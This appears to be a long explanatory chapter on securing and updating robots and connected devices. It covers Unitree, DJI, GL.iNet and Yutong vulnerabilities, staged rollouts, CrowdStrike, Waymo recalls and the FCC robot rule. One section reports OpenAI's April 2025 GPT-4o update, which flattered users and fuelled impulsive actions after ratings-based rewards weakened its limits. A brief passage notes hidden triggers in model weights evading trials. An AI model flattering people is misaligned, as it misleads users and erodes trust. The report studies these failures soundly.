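Unitree installed such a tunnel on the Go1, its older four-legged robot. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered it while tinkering with their own robots. Anyone who found a public web interface could see where Go1 robots were and, if a robot was online, watch its camera without logging in. If the owner had not changed the default password on the robot's internal computer, an attacker could also take full control.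 The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-2894.

Makris and Finisterre tested the flaw only on each other's robots. They also found that robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point. Unitree says it has shut the service down and that its newer models use a more secure version. Because the service ran on a server, shutting it down protected every Go1 at once, including those whose owners never install updates.

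Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether Unitree meant to create a backdoor or had simply designed the system badly, though the chair of the US House committee on China called it intentional. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside company's tunnel service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. It did not make clear whether the hackers were the two researchers or someone else. If they were someone else, criminals had already used the tunnel, but Axios reports no independent evidence of that. If Unitree's account is accurate, one stolen key was enough to alter programs on customers' robots.

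### Wireless set-up: UniPwn

A new robot needs its owner's Wi-Fi password, which the phone app sends over Bluetooth. The program that receives the password has to accept a message from a phone it has never connected to, and it often runs as root because it changes network settings.

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Wi-Fi set-up of Unitree robots, which they named UniPwn. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), it affects the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The robots encrypted their set-up messages with keys written into their software, and Makris had published those keys in July. Anyone with the keys could pass as an authorised user. The robot did not check the Wi-Fi name and password it received, so an attacker could send a command in their place and the robot would run it as root.

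According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw's entry in a vulnerability database, the flaw reached such different machines because all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, originally written for a four-legged research robot at MIT. Sharing code saves work and lets Unitree reuse a fix, but the company still has to deliver that fix to each model.

The researchers say an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over without a person's help. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot. GCVE lists the flaw as demonstrated, with no known use in attacks, and classes it as not automatable. The evidence for a takeover at close range is therefore strong, but spread from robot to robot was still a prediction in 2025.

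Makris also warned that an attacker could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and stop the robot from installing new firmware, without the owner noticing. An over-the-air fix would not help in that case, and someone would have to restore the robot another way.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. They say the company stopped replying in July, so they published. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them "in the near future". Makris was particularly worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, which was testing a Go2. He said the researchers had tried to warn the force before publishing but got no answer.

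Mayoral-Vilches, who was not involved in the discovery, advised owners to turn Bluetooth off and connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. If that network has no internet access, the robot won't receive over-the-air updates, so the owner has to reconnect it to the internet to get the fix.

### The G1 EDU in August 2026

Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, spent about three months examining the G1 EDU, the developer version of the humanoid. On 27 August 2026 he disclosed two separate ways to get root access.

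The first vulnerability, CVE-2026-76639, can be exploited from the robot's local network without a password and without using the update service. The robot's chatbot service accepts files as background knowledge but does not properly control where it saves them. Another service treats files as trusted because of the folder they are in and runs them as root. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10.

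An attack using the second vulnerability, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that the robot gives any nearby device an encrypted copy of the key that protects its wireless connections. Only Unitree's cloud service can decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a free account, without checking whether the account owned that robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi set-up program, where a memory error let them gain root access. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected and rates the severity at 7.7.

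This route reaches the motion control computer, which Unitree keeps closed to owners. According to Laflamme, an intruder could replace the robot's onboard AI models, tamper with its perception and movement programs, or disable collision detection. Any of these changes would bypass the maker's review, build and signing steps.

Laflamme also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another G1 nearby. He tested this on two robots in one room, which is stronger evidence of robot-to-robot attacks than there was for UniPwn. The test does not show how far an infection would spread through a warehouse.

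Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, including $4,000 for the Bluetooth flaw. He described the cooperation as close to ideal.

However, the repair was incomplete when he published. The cloud repair stopped strangers from getting a robot's key, but owners could still recover their own robot's key, and the underlying Bluetooth errors remained. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any firmware version that fixed either flaw, so owners did not know which update to look for. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) adds that nobody had confirmed whether other Unitree models were affected.

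### Cloud accounts: robot vacuums in 24 countries

Many home devices keep a connection open to a message server, called a broker, which passes commands from the owner's phone to the device and sends pictures or readings back. The broker has to check who is asking and which devices that person may control. If it makes only the first check, any customer can reach every other customer's devices. Unitree's cloud had the same kind of flaw in how it handled the G1's key.

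In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found this fault in his new Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. He wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his credentials also gave him access to the cameras, microphones, maps and status data of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. According to TechSpot (2026), he could also steer those robots, and the same servers handled several thousand portable power stations, which brought the number of exposed devices to more than 10,000.

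DroneXL (2026) attributes the exposure to a misconfigured broker. DroneXL had previously praised DJI for storing room maps on the robot instead of in the cloud, but local storage did not protect the live camera. Popular Science and TechSpot say Azdoufal could also see the maps, presumably because the robots sent them on request. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) reports that DJI issued a fix.

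Azdoufal reached strangers' devices by accident, and the reports don't describe any theft, harm or replacement of the robots' software. He didn't need to replace it, because the genuine software already carried out commands from the broker. Even a perfect signature check would not have prevented his access.

### GL.iNet: an attack through the maker's cloud

GL.iNet, a Chinese company, makes travel routers and KVMs, devices that let someone operate a computer remotely as if sitting at its keyboard. Owners can manage both through the company's cloud service, GoodCloud. In November 2026 attackers used that service to put malware on customers' devices.

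The flaw was again in the broker. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), anyone who controlled one GL.iNet device on the service could send forged messages to another device if they knew or guessed that device's MAC address, a hardware number that identifies it on a network. These addresses make poor passwords because the first half usually identifies the maker and the second half has only 16.8 million possible values.

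RemoteToHome Consulting, a firm that manages GL.iNet routers for customers, found a fault in the devices themselves. The program connecting a router to GoodCloud ran as root and executed commands hidden in a message without checking them. Cybernews' *Hackers infect GL.iNet routers and KVMs with malware* (2026) reports that this weakness dated from December 2024. When Help Net Security's *GL.iNet cloud compromise hits routers and KVMs, older backdoors also found* (2026) appeared on 23 November, GL.iNet had not confirmed that the attackers used the weakness.

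Seven months earlier, the company had strengthened the update check on several of its KVMs, which had not properly verified uploaded firmware (GL.iNet, *Security Advisories (Vulnerabilities and CVEs) April 15 2026*, 2026). But the attackers in November did not need to forge firmware.

RemoteToHome checked 199 routers and found signs of compromise on 166, or 83%.

| What RemoteToHome found | Routers |
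| --- | --- |
| A remote connection with root rights | 24 |
| An older backdoor, installed and running | 49 |
| A command, attributed to the attacker, that ran as root | 93 |
| None of these | 33 |

The 83% comes only from routers that RemoteToHome owned or managed. Almost all of them had GoodCloud switched on, and RemoteToHome could check only those that were online, so the figure does not apply to GL.iNet routers in general. The older backdoors are a separate problem. Someone had been installing them in batches since September 2025, and nobody has identified how.

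GL.iNet's own staff may account for some of the rest. *Fabricante de routers GL.iNet admitió que se conectó por su cuenta* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company admitted its technicians had opened root connections to customers' devices on 20 and 21 November to repair them. Researchers had suspected that the address receiving those connections belonged to the attackers. If all 24 remote connections were repairs, and those routers had no other signs of compromise, the total falls to 142. GL.iNet has not said which commands its staff ran, so the third group, which has 93 routers (47% of the sample), could also include some repairs.

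GL.iNet has not explained how it made the connections, how many devices it reached or whether owners agreed, according to Lebanon24's *اتصالات ظُنّ أنها لهجمات إلكترونية*, which draws on reporting by BleepingComputer. RemoteToHome says the connections were unencrypted. In laboratory tests, RemoteToHome redirected one of them and gained root access to the device, but it has no evidence that anyone did this to a customer.

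GL.iNet detected unusual activity at 03:08 UTC on 20 November and corrected the broker's permissions at 05:44, but its logs showed unauthorised activity from the day before. The correction blocked new infections but did not remove malware from devices that already had it. The company released firmware that removes the malware for seven KVM models on 22 November and for 18 router models on 23 November. On 24 November it released new router versions to remove a second malicious program, and on 1 December it released firmware for ten more models.

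GL.iNet (2026) told customers that they could install the first fixes and keep their settings. RemoteToHome found that upgrading a KVM this way preserved the password file and login keys, so an intruder who had added a key could get back in. GL.iNet now advises anyone who suspects an intrusion to reinstall the firmware without the old settings, avoid backups made on the affected device and replace every stored password and key. New firmware on a robot would likewise leave an intruder's changes in place if the update kept the settings file.

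By early December, GL.iNet had not published the total number of affected devices. It had promised an outside audit of its firmware, cloud services and source code.

### Programs that owners write or download

The Go2's phone app lets owners create small programs for the robot and share them through a community marketplace. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (February 2026) reports that the robot ran these programs as root without checking whether anyone had altered them or what they contained. The flaw, CVE-2026-27510, affects firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 when used with the Android app and is rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Laflamme is among those credited with finding it.

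The entry describes two ways to exploit the flaw. Someone with access to the owner's phone could change a stored program, which would then run when the owner pressed the controller button assigned to it. The button would stay assigned to the program after a restart. Someone could also publish a malicious program on the marketplace and take over every robot whose owner imported and ran it. The flaw has been demonstrated, but the entry does not report an attack on customers.

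Until a patch is available, Positive Technologies advises owners to avoid programs from untrusted sources, limit access to the phone and consider disabling the part of the software that runs these programs. Disabling it also removes a feature that owners may have bought the robot for.

### Closing the other routes

The most effective defence is to let only one service install or change code that runs with full rights, and to make that service check signatures. Every other program should have only the rights it needs. A Wi-Fi program, for example, needs to store a network name and password, but not to run commands. A cloud program can be limited to a fixed list of actions, such as "return to dock" or "report battery level".

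The rule should also apply to the maker's staff. If GL.iNet had sent its emergency repairs only as signed updates, researchers could have treated any unexpected root connection as a sign of attack instead of having to guess whose it was.

User programs need a different signature from Unitree's own updates, because the company can't sign a program that an owner has just written. The owner's phone could hold a private key and register the matching public key with the robot during set-up, perhaps while the owner holds down a button on the robot. The robot would then refuse a program that someone altered after the phone signed it. The robot should also run the program without root rights and prevent the program from changing the speed and force limits, because an owner may sign a harmful program without knowing it is harmful.

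Each robot also needs its own keys. To guard against a different kind of failure, the maker's cloud service has to check on every request that the account is allowed to control that particular device.

| Defence | Where it would have helped | Where it would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only signed updates can change code with full rights | UniPwn, Go2 user programs, GL.iNet | Romo, where the intruder needed no new code |
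| A different key for each robot | UniPwn, whose keys were shared | G1 EDU, where the cloud gave strangers the key |
| Cloud checks which devices an account may control | G1 EDU over Bluetooth, Romo, GL.iNet | Go2 programs from the marketplace |
| Owner signs user programs | Go2 program altered on the phone | Malicious program that the owner chooses to import |

### Deciding whose skills to trust

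Developers are also starting to offer robot skills, packages that add an ability to a robot, through marketplaces similar to app stores. If a robot accepts skills from many publishers, someone has to decide whose signatures it should trust. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that each operator decide, instead of one central authority. A hospital might accept skills only from publishers approved by a medical regulator, while a warehouse using the same robot might accept them from its own contractor.

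In this design, each site keeps a folder of the public keys it trusts. The operator copies a publisher's key file into the folder to trust that publisher, and deletes it to end that trust. A shared marketplace stores the packages but does not check them. When a robot installs a skill, the site's own software checks that the file matches its signature and that the signer's key is in the folder. The check works without an internet connection, which suits military or remote sites, and an operator can bring the packages on a USB stick.

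The researchers gave three simulated sites the same five packages, three signed by publisher A and one each by B and C. The first site trusted A and B and installed four packages. The second trusted A and C and also installed four, with C's package in place of B's. The third trusted only C and installed one. When the researchers added an attacker's key to the second site's folder, that site accepted the attacker's package, while the other two still refused it.

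They also ran 5,000 simulated attacks, 1,000 of each kind, with the software in strict mode.

| Attack | Rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Package from an unknown publisher | 100% |
| Package altered after signing | 100% |
| Forged signature of a trusted publisher | 100% |
| Package from a publisher the operator no longer trusts | 100% |
| Old version with a known flaw, with a minimum version set | 96.6% |
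| Old version with a known flaw, with no minimum version set | 0% |

The four perfect scores show that the software follows its rules, which is useful but expected, since each attack breaks a rule that the software checks directly. The downgrade result is more informative. All 34 old packages that got through had version numbers with stray spaces or test-release suffixes, which the software compared incorrectly. Qin and colleagues say this is easy to fix, but the minimum version setting was also off by default.

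Strict mode is optional. The software rejects altered packages in every mode, but by default it only warns about packages that are unsigned or from unknown publishers, then installs them, so an operator who keeps the default would get little protection. The tests ran on a laptop, with no physical robot, and covered only the installation check.

The basic version of Qin and colleagues' system needs only one signature, but operators can require several, for example from the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator. Unlike TUF, the system has no automatic way to replace keys. If a publisher's key is stolen, the operator has to delete it at every site, and any site that staff forget will keep accepting packages signed with it.

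The design also doesn't cover malicious code from a publisher the operator still trusts. To guard against that, the robot needs to limit what installed skills may do. For example, a towel-folding skill without permission to write to the settings file can't change the obstacle threshold, no matter who signed it.

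## Releasing an update in stages and undoing it

A robot that accepts only updates signed by its maker can still receive a faulty one. Reviewers and testers look for the faults they can think of, on the robots and floors they have. Some robots in the fleet have worn motors or old settings, and some customers use theirs in ways nobody at the company has tried.

### What a trial on part of the fleet can catch

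In a staged release to 10,000 of the wheeled robots, the maker might send 100 of them version 42, wait three days, send it to 1,000, wait again, and then send it to the rest.

The maker uses health checks to decide whether the release moves to the next stage. The updated robots report crashes, restarts, falls and emergency stops, and the maker compares the figures with those from robots still running version 41. A robot that stops reporting should count as a failure, since the worst updates leave a device unable to report.

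Suppose version 42 has a fault that shows up in 1 of 1,000 robots each day. Each robot then has a 0.999 chance of getting through a day without the fault. A trial of 100 robots for three days covers 300 robot-days, so the chance that the fault never appears is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The trial has a 26% chance of revealing the fault.

| Trial | Robot-days | Chance of seeing the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
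| 10 robots for 3 days | 30 | 3% |
| 100 robots for 3 days | 300 | 26% |
| 100 robots for 30 days | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 robots for 3 days | 3,000 | 95% |

The two stages together total 3,300 robot-days and give a 96% chance of detecting the fault. Sending version 42 to all 10,000 robots at once would reveal the fault on the first day, but it would affect about ten robots a day until the maker undid the update.

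The table assumes that someone notices a single occurrence and blames the update. This is reasonable for a robot that won't start, but not for a small rise in a common problem. If robots normally fall once in 100 robot-days and version 42 raises the rate to 1.1, a trial of 3,000 robot-days would produce about 33 falls instead of 30. Chance alone can change the count by five or six. The maker would need about 160,000 robot-days with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

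A trial cannot catch a fault if the condition that triggers it never occurs, however many robots take part. A robot that stumbles only on ramps will pass in a warehouse with a flat floor. Hidden triggers in model weights and delayed backdoors, like the one in SolarWinds' software, can escape a trial in the same way. Choosing trial robots from different sites, with different hardware and settings, is more likely to catch such faults than adding similar robots.

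### Two slots and a safe moment

Two-slot installation protects a single device from an update that won't run. The storage has room for two complete versions, and the update goes into the slot that is not in use:

1. The update service writes version 42 to the spare slot while the robot keeps working on version 41.
2. At a safe moment, the robot starts version 42 once. Its default is still version 41.
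3. Version 42 checks itself, for example by confirming that the motors respond and the sensors give plausible readings.
4. If the check succeeds, the start-up code makes version 42 the default. If it fails, the next start loads version 41. If the new version freezes, a watchdog (a timer that restarts the device unless the running program keeps resetting it) forces that restart.

One person who replied to hadiaali, the operator who had to update motor controllers by cable, installs controller firmware in much this way. The small start-up program that switches between the slots is normally not replaced, so a failed update can't damage it. Another reply recommended MCUboot, an open-source start-up program that offers two slots, signature checks and an automatic return to the previous version if the new one fails to start. With two slots, each version can use only half the chip's storage.

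A self-check that takes a few seconds will not find a fault that appears once in 1,000 robot-days, or an obstacle threshold of 0.10 metres. Returning to version 41 restores only what is in its slot. If version 42 changed a settings file stored elsewhere, the old program will start with the new settings. A raised version counter can also prevent the return to version 41.

Unlike a phone, a robot or car can't always restart safely. A robot arm may be holding a load, a car may be in traffic, and a standing legged robot can't go without its balance program for even one second. The machine therefore has to be parked or lying down, with its brakes on, nothing in its grip and enough battery to finish. An automatic reversal needs the same conditions, because it is another restart. Two slots help here too, since the robot can download and store the update while it works and has to stop only for the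 restart.

A robot that runs day and night may never have a safe moment to update. The maker or operator then has to set a deadline, after which the robot finishes its task, drives to its dock and updates.

### CrowdStrike: one faulty file and 8 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches company computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a small file caused such crashes on 19 July 2024.

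New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including a Microsoft certification programme. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out content files, which contain patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. The company classes these files as configuration data, not code.

In February 2024 the sensor gained a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that misuse a channel Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, because the sensor then never looked for that value. One of two patterns added on 19 July required a specific 21st value, so the sensor tried to read past the end of the list, in memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

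Several checks had failed to catch the mismatch. The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st place, as did the first content files sent to customers, which worked. The Content Validator, a separate program, checked the new patterns against the definition, which specified 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern in a realistic environment in the spring but did not repeat the test for each new pattern.

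CrowdStrike made the file itself, so protections against tampering, such as those its *Tech Analysis* describes, could not have stopped it.

CrowdStrike sent the file to customers without a staged release. More than 8 million Windows systems went into restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Linux and macOS computers don't use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes.

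CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet downloaded it but couldn't repair those that had crashed. The sensor loads early in start-up to catch malware that does the same, so an affected computer loaded the bad file again at each start and usually crashed before it could download the replacement. Technicians had to start many machines in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

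A staged release would have worked well for the CrowdStrike update because the fault appeared almost at once on ordinary machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 80,000 computers would have failed instead of 8 million. If the sensor had also gone back to its previous content file after a failed start, technicians could have avoided visiting most of those 80,000.

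CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list. The company now tests every new pattern and releases it in stages, with a waiting period between stages. Customers can also choose when and where they receive content files.

### GPT-4o: a trial that measured the wrong thing

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through a trial with users. On 24 and 25 April the company replaced the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, its chat service, with one that flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

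According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

The new version generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off". None of the tests required before release measured flattery, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

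More users or a longer trial would probably not have changed the result. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which of two answers people preferred. People can prefer the answer that agrees with them, so the fault could look like an improvement in the trial's results. A robot maker could make the same mistake by judging an update by deliveries per hour, because a robot that passes closer to people may deliver faster.

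By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and user feedback. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. It was much easier than CrowdStrike's recovery because the model runs on OpenAI's servers, so users had nothing to repair. But the rollback could not undo decisions that people had already made after talking to the flattering version.

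OpenAI promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, to test for flattery, and in some cases to add a trial phase in which volunteers give direct feedback.

### Waymo: recalls by software

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Under US law, a vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the fix is only a software update.

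In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported a defect in all 3,067 vehicles that ran its fifth-generation driving software and could operate without a driver. Some of these cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and it then sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus and had to move.

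Neither part caused the fault alone, so it was hard to find by testing the changed part. Most cars received the release in mid-September. The first known incident was on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It installed the fix in steps between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December it decided to issue a formal recall. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

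Twelve citations in 51 days across 3,067 cars is about one per 13,000 car-days. At that rate, a trial of 100 cars for three days would have had a 2% chance of producing one. Police don't see every violation, so the fault was more common than the citations suggest. But even if violations were ten times as common as citations, the trial would have had only about a 21% chance of producing one. A trial during a school holiday would also encounter almost no school buses.

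It is not clear that the fix worked. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is also studying several incidents, including two in January 2026. The agencies are trying to establish whether these incidents share a cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

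Returning to an old version does not fix a fault that the old version also has. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so Waymo had no recent good version to return to and instead restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It installed new software in every affected car between 16 and 29 June, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

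The problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the country. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo had no remedy except keeping the cars off freeways.

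Restricting what a device may do is often the quickest way to limit harm, because the maker does not have to understand the fault first. After a recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. It could act this quickly because it owns every car. A maker that has sold its robots to thousands of customers would have to persuade them to stop using a function they paid for.

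### Waiting to test or patching at once

During a staged release, part of the fleet stays on the old version. Police issued the last of Waymo's 12 citations on 14 November, nine days into the release of the fix. If the old version has a security flaw, the delay gives attackers more time to exploit it. CrowdStrike sends out content files separately from new sensor versions so that customers quickly get protection against new methods of attack.

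Attackers have become faster at exploiting flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. A fix can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions shows where the flaw was. A release spread over three weeks could leave most robots exposed to attacks on a flaw that the fix had revealed.

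Mandiant's average covers only exploited flaws, mostly in ordinary computer systems. Attackers may take longer to exploit flaws in robots because fewer ready-made tools exist for them. The weakness that may have let attackers into GL.iNet's routers was almost two years old when they attacked. A robot maker may therefore have more time than a maker of web servers, but it can't rely on that.

The argument for waiting is that fast updates also spread harm fast. A server that waited one day before updating would have avoided the fake cPGuard versions. A bad patch on a robot can injure someone, whereas many security flaws are never exploited.

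Whether to release a patch in stages or all at once depends on how fast attackers are exploiting the flaw. Suppose 10,000 robots share a flaw, a staged release takes six days, and one patch in 50 would disable the whole fleet if released at once. Releasing at once would disable 200 robots on average. If attackers take over 1% of unpatched robots a day, they would take over about 585 during a staged release, so the maker should release at once. At 0.1% a day, they would take over about 60, so a staged release is better. The two losses are equal at about 0.34% a day. This assumes that the stages catch every bad patch. Releasing at once also carries a 2% chance of losing all 10,000 robots, which a hospital might not accept even when the average loss is lower.

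Makers can reduce the conflict. A security fix released separately from new features is smaller and easier to test. Even an urgent fix can run for two hours on a varied group of robots before wider release, which is long enough to reveal a crash like CrowdStrike's. If the flaw lies partly in the maker's own servers, as with GL.iNet's message broker and Unitree's cloud service, the maker can block unauthorized access there first and take longer over the device update.

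## The maker's own power over devices, and the law

A staged release limits the harm from a maker's mistakes, but not from a harmful change that the maker makes on purpose, such as Volkswagen's test detection, or that a government orders it to send. Such a change passes every check because the maker signs it. Requiring several signatures does not help if all the signers work for the same company and obey the same order.

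### Ruter's test of a Yutong bus

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, had two electric buses examined inside a mountain, where rock blocks outside radio signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, the world's largest bus maker, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports Ruter's finding that the bus maker Yutong has direct digital access to each bus for over-the-air updates and diagnostics. This access reaches the systems that manage the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable. The experts also found flaws, since fixed, in the update platform of another company that lists Yutong as a customer.

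The cameras were not connected to the internet, so Yutong could not watch passengers through them. The Finnish MTV Uutiset report *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* adds that nobody could use the connection to steer a bus into an accident. Ruter's published findings do not mention any misuse by Yutong or any trial in which the testers shut a bus down remotely.

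Ruter found only one route from outside to the bus's critical functions, so it can easily isolate the bus. It is building firewalls and a mechanism that delays incoming signals so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) takes the simple design as a sign that nobody meant to hide a remote shut-off. That is weak evidence about intent, because a maker with an open update channel doesn't need a hidden shut-off.

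The VDL bus could not take over-the-air updates. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, a critical article in a German trade journal, asks why Ruter did not choose a modern European bus with online functions for comparison. The objection is fair, because the test shows that Yutong has remote access, but not that it has more access than a European competitor would. Manufacturers outside China also offer remote shut-off. According to OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, General Motors says its OnStar service can stop a stolen car from restarting and lets fleet managers disable vehicles remotely.

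### Yutong's reply

Yutong called remote control or deactivation from China technically impossible. electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the bus's connection unit has no physical link to steering, propulsion or brakes. But Ruter's finding concerned the battery and power supply. Even if Yutong is right about the steering and brakes, Ruter could also be right that Yutong could strand a bus, because a bus can't drive without battery power. Settling the matter would require tracing which commands the connection unit can send to the battery system.

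Yutong also says that it tells customers about each update and installs it only after they agree. Its British importer, Pelican, told the trade magazine routeone that Yutong cannot change or slow a bus without the owner's involvement. Yutong cannot override the owner if the bus itself refuses each update until the owner approves it with a key that Yutong doesn't hold. But if only Yutong's server checks for approval, the company could send an update without the owner's agreement. Yutong's published statements don't specify which method it uses.

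Owners can also remove the SIM card, and Yutong says this does not affect normal driving. Some Finnish bus operators have cut the connection. Johanna Wallin of Helsinki's transport authority told MTV Uutiset that doing so disables remote diagnosis and may affect repairs under warranty. Yutong made about a quarter of the authority's buses, and Finland expects to use city buses for evacuations in an emergency.

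Other governments investigated but did not impose a ban. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere'de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports that British officials found remote shut-off "technically possible" but found no evidence that anyone had used it. About 700 Yutong electric buses run in Britain. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Denmark's largest transport company announced tighter security in September 2026, almost a year after Ruter published its findings.

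### The US listing of foreign-made robots

The United States went further with robots. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to approve almost every product that emits radio signals before anyone can import or sell it. It also keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it may not approve anything on that list. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. The agencies behind the decision warned that hostile parties could spy on Americans through these devices or "remotely commandeer the robots". Their evidence included the flaw that exposed thousands of robot vacuums.

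The rule applies to new models. Companies may still import and sell models that the FCC approved earlier, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that any new variant needs a new approval.

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains which machines count as advanced robotic devices. They must move over the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), and have a sensor, control software and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. Humanoids, four-legged robots, delivery robots and many household robots qualify. The definition leaves out cars, medical devices and fixed factory arms, and drones have their own entry on the list.

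The definition of software includes firmware and model weights, whether the weights are on the robot or on a remote server. A robot whose AI model runs in a data centre therefore isn't exempt from the rule just because it carries no software of its own.

Whether a robot counts as foreign, however, does not depend on its software. It counts as domestic if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the total cost of components, rising to 75% for deliveries from 2029. A robot assembled in Ohio with 70% American components by cost would fall outside this listing until 2029, even if engineers in China wrote and signed its updates. A robot assembled in Sweden would fall under it immediately, even if its updates came from California. The rule keeps out many foreign machines, but it does not directly address who can change a robot after sale.

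Makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption. The application must state where the onboard software comes from, so the department can consider the software's origin, which the definition leaves out. It must also include a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment, and arrive by 1 January 2028. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*, the first two exemptions went in September 2026 to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, and ANSCER, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Neither exemption has an end date, provided that the company keeps to its plan and its products pass further vetting.

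### Why the FCC allows updates to existing robots

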